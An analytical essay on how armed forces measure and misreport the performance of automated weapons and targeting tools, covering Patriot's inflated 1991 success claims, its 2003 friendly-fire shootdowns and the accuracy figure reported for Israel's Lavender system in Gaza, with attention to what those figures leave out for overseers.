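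This argument is strong when an army is short of drones. Giving every unit the same number would waste some of them, and officials in Kyiv may know less than a brigade commander about which model works against the local jamming. But a high score can reflect luck as well as skill. A unit facing crowds of exposed infantry will earn more points than an equally good unit on a quiet or heavily jammed sector, and the extra drones will help it earn still more. Fedorov says the marketplace adds to ordinary government supplies rather than replacing them, which limits this effect.

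### What neither count includes

The truck tallies had no entry for civilians. Nalty writes that Laotians loyal to the government had "presumably fled" the area around the trail. Yet he also describes hill people burning undergrowth to clear farmland, with smoke that hid the roads from aircraft, so some people still lived there. If a crew set fire to a farmer's truck, the tally would have counted it as an enemy truck carrying a ton of military supplies. The short-lived estimate of deaths could not identify civilians either, because it assumed that all the dead were travelling on the trail, operating it or defending it.

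In Ukraine the video can show much more, but only if somebody submits it. A unit that hits a civilian car by mistake has nothing to gain from sending in the footage. Checking the footage can expose false claims of success but not unreported mistakes. The ministry's totals are for Russian soldiers and equipment, so an overseer cannot learn from them how often pilots chose the wrong target.

Even a genuine video can leave open whether a kill was lawful. In the footage the Post describes, the soldier notices the drone at the last moment, throws his hands above his head and starts to run. The Post took this for panic, and the second video left little doubt that he was dead. But raised hands can also mean surrender, and the law forbids attacking someone who is clearly surrendering. A reviewer who only has to confirm the kill does not have to decide whether the soldier was panicking or surrendering.

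Ukraine could fill some of these gaps more easily than the Air Force could have in Laos, because its drones already carry cameras. The ministry could require units to submit footage of every strike, including misses and mistakes, and could publish how many claims its reviewers reject and why. Units would have to be confident that they would not lose their next delivery of drones for reporting a mistake.

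## The Patriot missile system, from success claims in 1991 to friendly fire in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. In the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders announced that it had stopped nearly every Iraqi Scud missile it engaged, but investigators later found little evidence for this. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The apparent success of 1991 had encouraged the Army to rely on an automatic mode that it had once told crews not to use.

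### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, typically eight launchers, and a control station where a computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a Patriot left in this mode is an autonomous weapon system. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

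John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned from one of the main contractor's engineers that the developers had adapted the firing logic from Safeguard. Once a Safeguard crew gave permission to engage, the computer ran most of the battle by itself. That was reasonable for a system meant to stop the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, because almost any mistake would have been better than letting a warhead through.

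Patriot covers lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft may fly near hostile ones and a radar track is much easier to misread. Hawley calls the automatic logic "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. A person with enough time and skill can sometimes resolve the ambiguity, but the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence the computer's decisions.

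Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was already available and might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

### What the Army claimed in 1991

Iraq had modified its Scuds to fly about 600 kilometres, twice their original range. They came in faster than the missiles Patriot's designers had planned for, and they tended to break up on the way down, leaving a stream of debris behind the warhead. About 80 landed in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia. Patriot crews engaged 44 to 47 of these, meaning they fired at least one missile at each.

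On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush said at a factory of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, that Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992). Four later reviews record that the claims then shrank: *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992) and *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (House Committee on Government Operations).

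| Date | Official claim |
|---|---|
| February 1991 | 41 of 42 Scuds intercepted |
| March 1991 | 96% success |
| May 1991 | 69% success |
| December 1991 | Over 80% success in Saudi Arabia and over 50% in Israel |
| February 1992 | About 70% success overall, with the same figures for the two countries |
| April 1992 | 70% of Scuds hit in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel, with high confidence that Patriot destroyed 25% of the warheads |

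The 70 per cent figure of February 1992 came from the Army's project manager for Patriot. He counted an engagement as a success if Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead, or knocked it off course so that it landed outside the protected area.

Richard Davis, who directed work on the Army at the audit office GAO, told a House subcommittee that the project manager's records did not support his figure. One of the two main documents was a spreadsheet that an officer had compiled from telephone calls to keep himself and his colleagues informed about the war. In several entries, operators reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The officer told Davis's team that he had never intended the spreadsheet for analysing Patriot's performance.

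The other document was a draft report on ground damage, based on the work of one engineer who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia. He covered only about a third of the engagements there and reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when people had often filled in the crater and removed the debris. In the report, a warhead counted as destroyed in the air by Patriot unless somebody had found damage on the ground, although some units had never looked for any. Hildreth, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, found that in about a fifth of the claimed kills the warhead could have landed in open or thinly populated country.

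Patriot's computer records were also unreliable evidence of success. The computer recorded a "probable kill" when the missile exploded near the target's predicted position. The House committee reports that it would do so even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed to destroy a warhead.

Some Scuds were also duds before any Patriot reached them. On 19 January 1991, before Patriot was working in Israel, a warhead fell through a building in Tel Aviv without exploding and ended up intact in a jewellery shop on the ground floor. If a Patriot crew had fired at that Scud, the Army would probably have counted it as a kill.

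The people who scored the engagements had a stake in the result. The House committee describes a team of nine officials from the Patriot programme office and related Army offices, working with Raytheon staff. By April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its analysis. Sullivan and colleagues describe the company's role as technical support, with Army officials doing the official scoring. On either account, the programme was assessing its own performance, as the Air Force had done with its attacks on trucks in Laos. The committee thought that Bush and his commanders probably did not know the claims were false when they repeated them.

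GAO then examined the engagements in which the Army was most confident. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), published that September, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9 per cent of all engagements. The evidence was weaker in another 16 per cent, the rest of the Army's 25 per cent, where radar data showed only that the Patriot had come close. GAO concluded that nobody had collected the data to establish Patriot's success rate. The 9 per cent should not be treated as that rate, since most of the failures were also unproven.

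### Postol's videotapes

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleague George Lewis looked for the missing evidence in television news footage of 33 attempts to intercept Scuds, in 18 engagements. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) reports many clear misses and a few hits, but no unambiguous case of a destroyed warhead.

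Their method used the fireball from the exploding Patriot as a fixed point, because air friction stops the fireball almost at once. A television camera records 30 frames a second, and at a typical height a Scud moves about 70 metres between frames. In an engagement over Riyadh on 26 January 1991, the first frame with the fireball showed the Scud about nine times that far away. If the Patriot exploded in or near the Scud's path, it missed by about 630 metres, when it needed to explode within a few metres of the Scud.

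Experts consulted by GAO disputed an earlier count, in which Postol had found 24 clear misses in 31 incidents. *Postol's Video Analysis* (GAO, 1992) lists their objections. They argued that the video's frame rate was too slow, that one camera cannot measure distance in three dimensions, and that news editors might have spliced together different engagements. They also disputed Postol's estimate that the fireball was more than 100 metres across; an Army test photograph showed one about ten metres across. GAO concluded that the tapes could not show how many Scuds Patriot had hit or missed, but it had not done its own technical review.

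The frame rate of the tapes is a good reason to doubt a miss of 50 metres but gives little reason to doubt one of 600 metres. Sullivan and colleagues, a panel of physicists convened by the American Physical Society, reviewed the technical objections to the tapes, judged them "largely wanting" and thought the Army should have used the tapes. They did not make their own estimate of Patriot's performance, and the usable footage covered only slightly more than half of the engagements.

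Patriot's true success rate is unknown, but it was probably much lower than even the Army's reduced claims. Israel's own studies credited it with destroying one or two warheads at most. The one respectable argument on the Army's side came from Charles Zraket, a former head of the research organisation MITRE, who told Congress that some 30 Scuds had fallen on inhabited areas in each country and should have caused far more destruction without Patriot. But Scuds were very inaccurate, and according to Lewis and Postol's notes, fewer than one in four caused casualties or significant damage.

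### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

After the radar first detected an object, the computer predicted where it would be a moment later if it were a Scud, and checked only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second from the last restart. One tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, and the computer stored numbers in only 24 bits, so it lost a tiny fraction of a second whenever it converted the count. This error grew the longer the system ran. After eight hours it was 0.0275 seconds, which moved the range gate by about 55 metres. The Dhahran battery had been running for over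 100 hours, and its error was about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels 687 metres in that time, so the radar was searching the wrong part of the sky.

The Army had received a warning two weeks earlier. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders refused to do for fear of causing a shutdown. On 11 February the Israelis' data showed that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. Since the error grew steadily, simple multiplication would have given a limit of about 20 hours.

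Army officials did not do this calculation, because they assumed nobody ran a battery for that long. They wrote a software correction, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took about a minute, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

A success rate calculated per engagement leaves out Dhahran, because the battery did not engage the Scud. A record of how the system behaved over time could have saved the soldiers killed there. An official with no knowledge of binary arithmetic could have asked how many hours the system could run continuously before it became unreliable.

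### How success turned into trust

Hawley writes that the Army left the Gulf War "very full of itself" about Patriot. This self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. The Army also had a practical reason to use that mode, since a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for people to control every step of an interception. But crews could also use a semi-automatic mode. The batteries in Israel switched to it on 26 January 1991, which according to Lewis and Postol's notes let them aim at the fastest-falling object, the warhead, instead of the debris.

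Patriot had also fired at false targets during the war, a fault that mattered more for the safety of friendly aircraft than for defence against Scuds. Of the 158 Patriots fired, about 24 were launched by accident with no target, and about 47 others were fired at debris. Lewis and Postol cite a 1992 article in the trade newspaper *Defense Week* that attributed errant launches to electronic noise from American equipment. None of these missiles hit an aircraft, but one could have if an aircraft had been in its path. Dillon and Tinsley studied near misses of this kind, which people tend to count as successes. Davis pointed out to Congress that the project manager's assessment omitted how often Patriot had fired at false targets.

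In 1992 Hawley wrote a working paper on what research about people and automation implied for air defence. He urged the Army's system and training developers to be cautious in using the automatic mode, but "got nowhere". The Army later reduced both the experience of its Patriot crews and the training it gave them. Crews practised fixed drills, and their units certified them for duty if they completed the steps correctly. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if somebody is sitting at the controls.

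Hawley's account deserves some caution because he lost an argument and later felt vindicated. But he wrote the warning 11 years before the shootdowns, and a senior specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley makes a more modest claim, that researchers in his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make with a system but not when or how often.

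By the end of 1992, GAO and the House committee had publicly discredited the success figures, but the Army did not become noticeably more cautious, and his account does not explain why. Corrected results alone were evidently not enough to change how the Army used the weapon.

### The Tornado and the F-18

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery's computer classified a Royal Air Force Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the battery to defend itself against such a missile without asking permission. Patriot had equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones by their radio signals, but it performed poorly. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry quoted in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024). They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

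Both weaknesses were known before the shootdowns. Operational testers had found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army had not corrected the fault or covered it in operators' training. The problem with identifying friendly aircraft had appeared in exercises. A Pentagon advisory panel that reviewed the shootdowns in 2005 wrote that it was "puzzled" that nobody had secured support for a proper fix.

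Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it, without hurting anyone. Ding cites pilots who feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them.

Commanders meanwhile wanted another check before each shot. Hawley explains that they left the system in automatic mode but told units to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher to ready. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director, who coordinated the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

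The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure. The first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile flew to where the ballistic missile was expected to be, switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F-18 instead. The pilot died. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

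The commanders' safeguard kept a person in the process, but it also meant that the decision to fire was made through an order that did not mention firing. An overseer who asked whether a human had to act before each launch would have been told yes, which was true but misleading.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley calls this judgement hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence. The Army later added checks and taught operators to question the computer's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley still considered the training too short.

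### Two in 11, or three in 12

Hawley counts two friendly-fire incidents in 11 engagements (18 per cent), while Ding counts three in 12 (25 per cent). The difference is almost certainly the F-16, which Ding includes and Hawley does not, since adding it to both counts turns two in 11 into three in 12. Hawley's figure better measures how often Patriot fired on its own side, because the battery that locked on to the F-16 never launched a missile.

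The record from 1991 had looked much better, with no friendly fire in roughly 46 engagements, but a clean record of that length is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose every engagement carries the same independent chance *p* of hitting a friendly aircraft. The chance of *n* engagements without an accident is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the record cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence. For small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

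With 46 engagements, the limit is about 6 per cent. The 1991 record of no hits on friendly aircraft was therefore compatible with a system that hits one in every 16 engagements. At that rate, the chance of two or more such accidents in 11 engagements is about 15 per cent.

Even the 6 per cent limit applies only if conditions stay the same, and by 2003 crews had less experience and the Army had new software and a new missile. If the accident rate had been the same in both wars, the chance of both accidents falling among the 11 engagements of 2003 rather than the 46 of 1991 would have been only about 3 per cent. This suggests that the danger had grown, though two accidents are too few to show by how much or why.

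Engagements may also be the wrong thing to count when judging the risk of friendly fire. That risk depends on how often a friendly aircraft came within range of a battery that might misidentify it, and an engagement count leaves out the times when the crew correctly held fire. It also gives no weight to the missiles fired into empty sky in 1991. An overseer who heard "no friendly fire" after that war needed to ask how many opportunities for it there had been.

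### Ding's explanation: the users came too late

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks investigators of military accidents usually don't look back far enough. He argues that many accidents begin years earlier, when officials and contractors decide what the software should do without enough advice from the people who will operate it. The American armed forces have typically bought software in a fixed sequence called the waterfall model. Officials write the requirements, the contractor designs and builds the system, and the users try it near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive.

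According to Ding, this produces accidents in three ways. Designers build confusing controls, miss dangers that an experienced operator would have foreseen, and leave known faults in place because fixing them would cost too much. He cites Hawley, who remembered an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The contractor had already spent the money, so the Army fielded the panel anyway. Dhahran is an example of a missed danger, because the engineers did not expect crews to run a battery for days without a restart.

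Ding presents his theory as an alternative to blaming operators or their training. He argues that better-trained crews could have done little in 2003, because they had little time and poor information about which aircraft were friendly. One reason to doubt this is that, according to an American commander, Israeli soldiers in 1991 worked around a software flaw within days. But they had repeated attacks to learn from, unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado.

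Hawley's and Ding's accounts are less opposed than they look. Hawley also criticises the waterfall model, and thinks changing it is even harder than designing automation that people can work with. Much of Ding's evidence on Patriot comes from Hawley, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Ding's choice of cases is a larger weakness. He examines three sets of accidents involving systems built under the waterfall model, and one success, the planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, whose developers worked closely with its users. But that software scheduled flights and did not have to distinguish a missile from a jet in one minute. To show how much the waterfall model adds to the risk of accidents, he would also need to count the weapons that contractors built this way without such accidents.

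### The USS Vincennes

One of Ding's other cases is the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a computerised combat system that helped the crew track and classify aircraft. Navy investigators found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might.

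In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis, had pushed for a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and how fast. His managers refused, partly for good reasons such as limited screen space and the risk of overloading the crew with information. Jaffe's supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for one. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy's advice came from senior officers on the project who had no experience of operating these systems. During the fight, the crew of the Vincennes therefore had to work out the change in altitude by comparing readings taken at different times.

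The missing display may not have caused the mistake. In another reconstruction, Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a distant carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they may have received the altitude of an aircraft that really was descending. If so, Jaffe's display would have confirmed their error, and they would instead have needed an alert that the track number had changed. Both explanations concern the system's design, but they call for different fixes.

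Testing had not prepared the Navy for this. A GAO report published three weeks after the shootdown found that crews in Aegis trials could guess roughly when and from where a mock attack would come. The auditors had finished their interviews months before the airliner was hit, so their criticism was not hindsight.

The official investigators mentioned the ship's captain more than 70 times in their 153-page report but never RCA. Ding takes this as a sign of how narrowly the military investigates its accidents. But the investigators' focus on the captain does not show that they blamed the wrong people. He had chosen to chase Iranian gunboats, which left his crew less time to identify the aircraft.

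Aegis recorded its data on tape, and Hildreth recounts that the tapes proved officers had misremembered basic facts, such as whether the airliner was climbing or descending. An operator who had pressed the wrong button 23 times also misremembered, reporting that he had pressed the correct one a few times. Three years later, the American Patriot units in Saudi Arabia went to war without such recorders, so the Army had to rely heavily on what people remembered.

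### Were the accidents inevitable?

Two older theories explain such accidents differently. Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents holds that some systems will eventually fail whatever their operators do. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Supporters of the theory of high-reliability organisations are more optimistic. They point to aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, whose crews have run dangerous technology with very few accidents, and they credit experienced staff, constant wariness, attention to small failures, and a willingness to let the person who knows most decide.

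The F-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory well, because a false track, a well-meant safeguard, an ambiguous order and an aircraft in the wrong place combined in a few seconds of confusion. The Tornado shootdown fits it badly, because testers had found the fault beforehand. A high-reliability organisation would have taught every crew about that fault, even if it could not repair the software. Hawley draws on both theories, calling the shootdowns normal accidents and adding that the Army's Patriot units did not meet the standard of a high-reliability organisation in 2003 and still did not in 2017.

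Ding agrees that both theories explain part of what happened, but objects that they mostly address what happens after a weapon enters service. His own theory best explains why a known fault remained in the system in 2003, while the high-reliability theory best explains why the crews had not learned about it. Neither the system's complexity nor its speed made those two failures inevitable.

The theories suggest different questions for an overseer, none of which requires engineering knowledge. A legislator could ask how many months a typical operator has spent in the job, which of the faults found by the Pentagon's testers are still unfixed, and when an ordinary soldier first tried the controls. If Congress had asked the first two questions about Patriot in 2002, honest answers would have revealed the inexperienced crews and the fault that killed the men in the Tornado, neither of which was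 reflected in the 1991 success rate.

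## Israel's Lavender system and its sampled accuracy figure

In April 2024 two linked Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military had used software called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers who described Lavender said the army knew that roughly one name in ten was wrong and went ahead anyway. American leaders, by contrast, had trusted Patriot because they believed a success rate that was far too high. Lavender's accuracy figure may well have been right, but it covered only a small part of the harm.

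### How the army came to rely on Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The officers said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers had trained it on data about known militants, and it searched for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and lists suspicious characteristics such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone or address.

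Staff set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. Lavender was a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, because a person still approved each strike.

In earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after officers cross-checked the evidence against each one. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which relays The Guardian's account of the same testimony, adds that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser signed it off. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as this kind of target, whatever their rank, which made the list far too long for the old procedure.

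About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of Lavender's names by hand and found 90 per cent of them correct. The army then approved its broad use. From then on, the sources said, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why Lavender had marked someone. The main figures come from different people:

| Reported figure | What it refers to | Who supplied it |
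|---|---|---|
| 37,000 names | People Lavender marked as suspected militants, at its peak | Four of the six officers |
| Several hundred names | Size of the random sample | Unnamed officers, number not given |
| 90% accuracy | Share of the sample that staff found to be affiliated with Hamas | Unnamed officers, number not given |
| About 20 seconds | Time spent checking that a target was male | One officer, "B." |
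| 15 or 20 civilians | Most who could die in a strike on one junior militant | Two officers, one for each number |

+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up published the same month, attributes the 20-second check to more than one officer, but in the original article B. was describing his own routine. He checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks and a woman's name probably meant an error. Hearing a voice was enough to confirm this. He said he did dozens of these checks a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

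The timing is also unclear. In the later part of the article, which TRANSCEND Media Service republished, an officer called E. says the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war. That is hard to reconcile with an approval about two weeks in. Either the approval came earlier or the strikes lasted longer than E. remembered.

### The Israeli military's denial

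In a reply to The Guardian, published in full, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of confirmed militants whom the IDF may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions.

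In its reply, the army also rejects the claims about civilian deaths. It says commanders assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, not for whole categories of targets, and do not strike when the harm would be excessive. It says they choose munitions to suit the target and its surroundings, most of which are precision-guided, and that trained pilots can drop unguided bombs accurately with the help of onboard computers. It also says that its legal policy did not change during the war, that it investigates exceptional incidents, and that Hamas uses civilians as human shields. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

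In June 2024 the military published a further explanation of its data tools. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the military said that these tools "do not generate orders for strikes" and that being included in Lavender did not by itself make anyone a lawful target.

Parts of the two accounts are compatible. The army describes its directives, while the officers describe their practice, and practice similarly differed from the targeting rules that the Obama administration declassified. Most munitions could also have been precision-guided even if, as three officers said, the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants. But the army's denial that any such predictive system exists is hard to accept. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known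 militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions.

### What later reporting added

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The organisation cautioned that it could not fully establish what data went into Lavender.

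The Washington Post later conducted its own interviews with Israeli soldiers. *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, by TRT World, part of Turkey's state broadcaster, summarises the Post's findings. Soldiers described using facial recognition software to match photographs taken inside people's homes against the Lavender database. Their accounts support the existence of the database and its use in targeting, and suggest that staff sometimes had evidence beyond a voice. They do not provide a second measurement of accuracy.

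In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their legal paper on Lavender, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak say that the software used positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, developers give the software some confirmed examples of militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, so it has no confirmed examples of civilians to learn from. Woodcock says the two relied on journalism based on anonymous sources, particularly Abraham's, and judged it technically plausible, so their paper is not independent confirmation. Rehak also estimates that strikes on 100 junior militants would kill at least 1,500 civilians, but this assumes that each strike would kill as many civilians as the rules allowed.

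No outsider has audited the 90 per cent accuracy figure, which rests on what a few officers recalled of an internal check. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully verify the reports unless the army opens its systems to inspection. There is good evidence that a scoring system exists, and fairly good evidence of pressure for speed.

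### What 90 per cent means

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender had marked 3,700 people by mistake. Nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

The sample size limits how precise the rate can be. For a random sample of *n* names of which a share *p* is correct, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 300, this is 3.4 percentage points, so the true error rate could lie between 6.6 and 13.4 per cent, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people on the full list. With 500 names, the margin would shrink to 2.6 points. A sample of this size is enough to show that thousands of names were probably wrong, so the commanders did not need a larger one to see the danger.

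The choice of rate matters more than the size of the sample. The reported figure is the share of marked people who were correctly marked. An official could instead have reported the share of non-militants whom Lavender correctly left unmarked. The 3,700 people wrongly marked were about 0.16 per cent of the roughly 2.26 million people in Gaza who were not militants, so a briefing could truthfully describe the same performance as 99.8 per cent accuracy. A non-technical overseer given any accuracy figure should ask what it is a percentage of.

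### What the rate left out

The accuracy rate depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham first says that the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas", and later that 10 per cent of the targets were not in its military wing at all. The difference matters because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil servants. The army says a person is a lawful target if they belong to an organised armed group or take a direct part in the fighting. If the checkers counted any tie to Hamas as correct, more than 10 per cent of the names could have been unlawful targets.

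The training data gives some reason to suspect this. A source who worked with Lavender's data science team said the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including staff of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Software trained on these people's communication patterns would tend to pick out other people who communicated like civilians.

The threshold also moved. B. said that staff were under constant pressure to produce more targets, and that on days without enough they attacked people with lower ratings. An average accuracy figure can hide a higher error rate among those people. Suppose that 20,000 of the 37,000 people had high ratings and 95 per cent of them were militants, while the other 17,000 had lower ratings and only 84 per cent were. The whole list would still be 90 per cent accurate. But once the air force had attacked the people with high ratings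 and moved on to the rest, about one in six of its targets would not be militants.

Some errors arose only after Lavender had produced a name. B. said most of its mistakes came from phones that a militant had given to a son, a brother or a stranger. If the man gave his phone away after Lavender named him, checking whether he was in Hamas would not catch the error. Officers also said that hours could pass between an alert that a man was home and the bombing of the house, and that he had sometimes left by then.

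The accuracy figure's largest omission was the other people in the building. The officers said that the army usually attacked junior militants at home at night, because they were easier to find there, and one gave the example of a militant in a house with ten civilians. Suppose the air force bombs 100 houses, each containing one suspected militant and ten civilians, and kills everyone in them. If 90 per cent of the suspects are militants, 110 people die in the ten houses that contain no militant, and 90 militants and 900 civilians die in the other 90. Perfect identification would save the 110 but none of the 900, who die because of where the army chose to strike and how many civilian deaths it allowed.

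The army also used software to estimate how many people were in a house, according to the article republished by TRANSCEND Media Service. The software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood was thought to have left, a house with ten residents counted as five people, even if displaced families had moved in. The army skipped its usual check on who had died after strikes on junior militants, so it could not learn whether these estimates or the 90 per cent accuracy figure had been right.

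The records may also have hidden mistakes. Another report from a Turkish state broadcaster, TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, summarises a newer +972 investigation, which reported that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after the software had marked them. If that is true, people Lavender had marked by mistake would appear in the records as correctly identified.

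### Killing as a system

Renic and Schwarz argue that killing with autonomous weapons is always systematic, because someone has to define in advance what counts as a target and the weapon then applies that definition repeatedly. They think this encourages people to value those targeted less, as instances of a category, and erodes the moral agency of those who do the killing. A commander approves a category of targets instead of deciding about each person, and an operator has little left to decide.

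Their article opens with letters between the philosopher Günther Anders and Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot. Anders feared that technology was making people into parts of a machine, able to do terrible things without knowing it. Eatherly is an awkward example of this, since he felt immense guilt over his fairly minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima.

The officers' testimony fits the argument closely, even though Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. One said that "mistakes were treated statistically" and staff could go ahead without knowing whether the machine was right about a particular man. Another called low-ranking targets "garbage targets". This officer had been surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill someone so unimportant, so the phrase expresses some disapproval as well as contempt.

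The argument is weaker as an explanation of the killing. In +972 Magazine's follow-up, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch calls the technology problematic but stresses that people decided how to use it. The army could have run the same software with a high threshold, an hour's review of each name and a ban on bombing family homes. It had already decided to attack junior militants when the system made it practical to attack tens of thousands of them.

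### The loss of moral skill

Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, is more concerned with what happens to soldiers over time. He fears the same moral deskilling that Longo warned of among operators of drone swarms. He draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who follows Aristotle in holding that people acquire virtues by practice. Güneysu concludes that experienced soldiers would lose the skill of restraint and recruits would never fully gain it.

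Güneysu combines this with the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of how people lose their restraints against massacre. Kelman named three causes: authorisation, which relieves people of having to choose, routinisation, which leaves them few occasions to think about what they are doing, and dehumanisation. Güneysu argues that a successful machine can take over the authority's role, so that soldiers treat its suggestions as orders from a veteran. The officers similarly said that the army had in effect asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order.

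Güneysu acknowledges Vallor's critics. Nigel Biggar expects soldiers to become "differently skilled" rather than less skilled, and Guha and Galliott consider Vallor's prediction speculative. Güneysu replies that researchers have documented deskilling in civilian work such as nursing, and that armies are unlikely to be an exception. That is a fair reason to look for deskilling among soldiers, but nursing skills are not the same as a readiness to refuse an unlawful attack.

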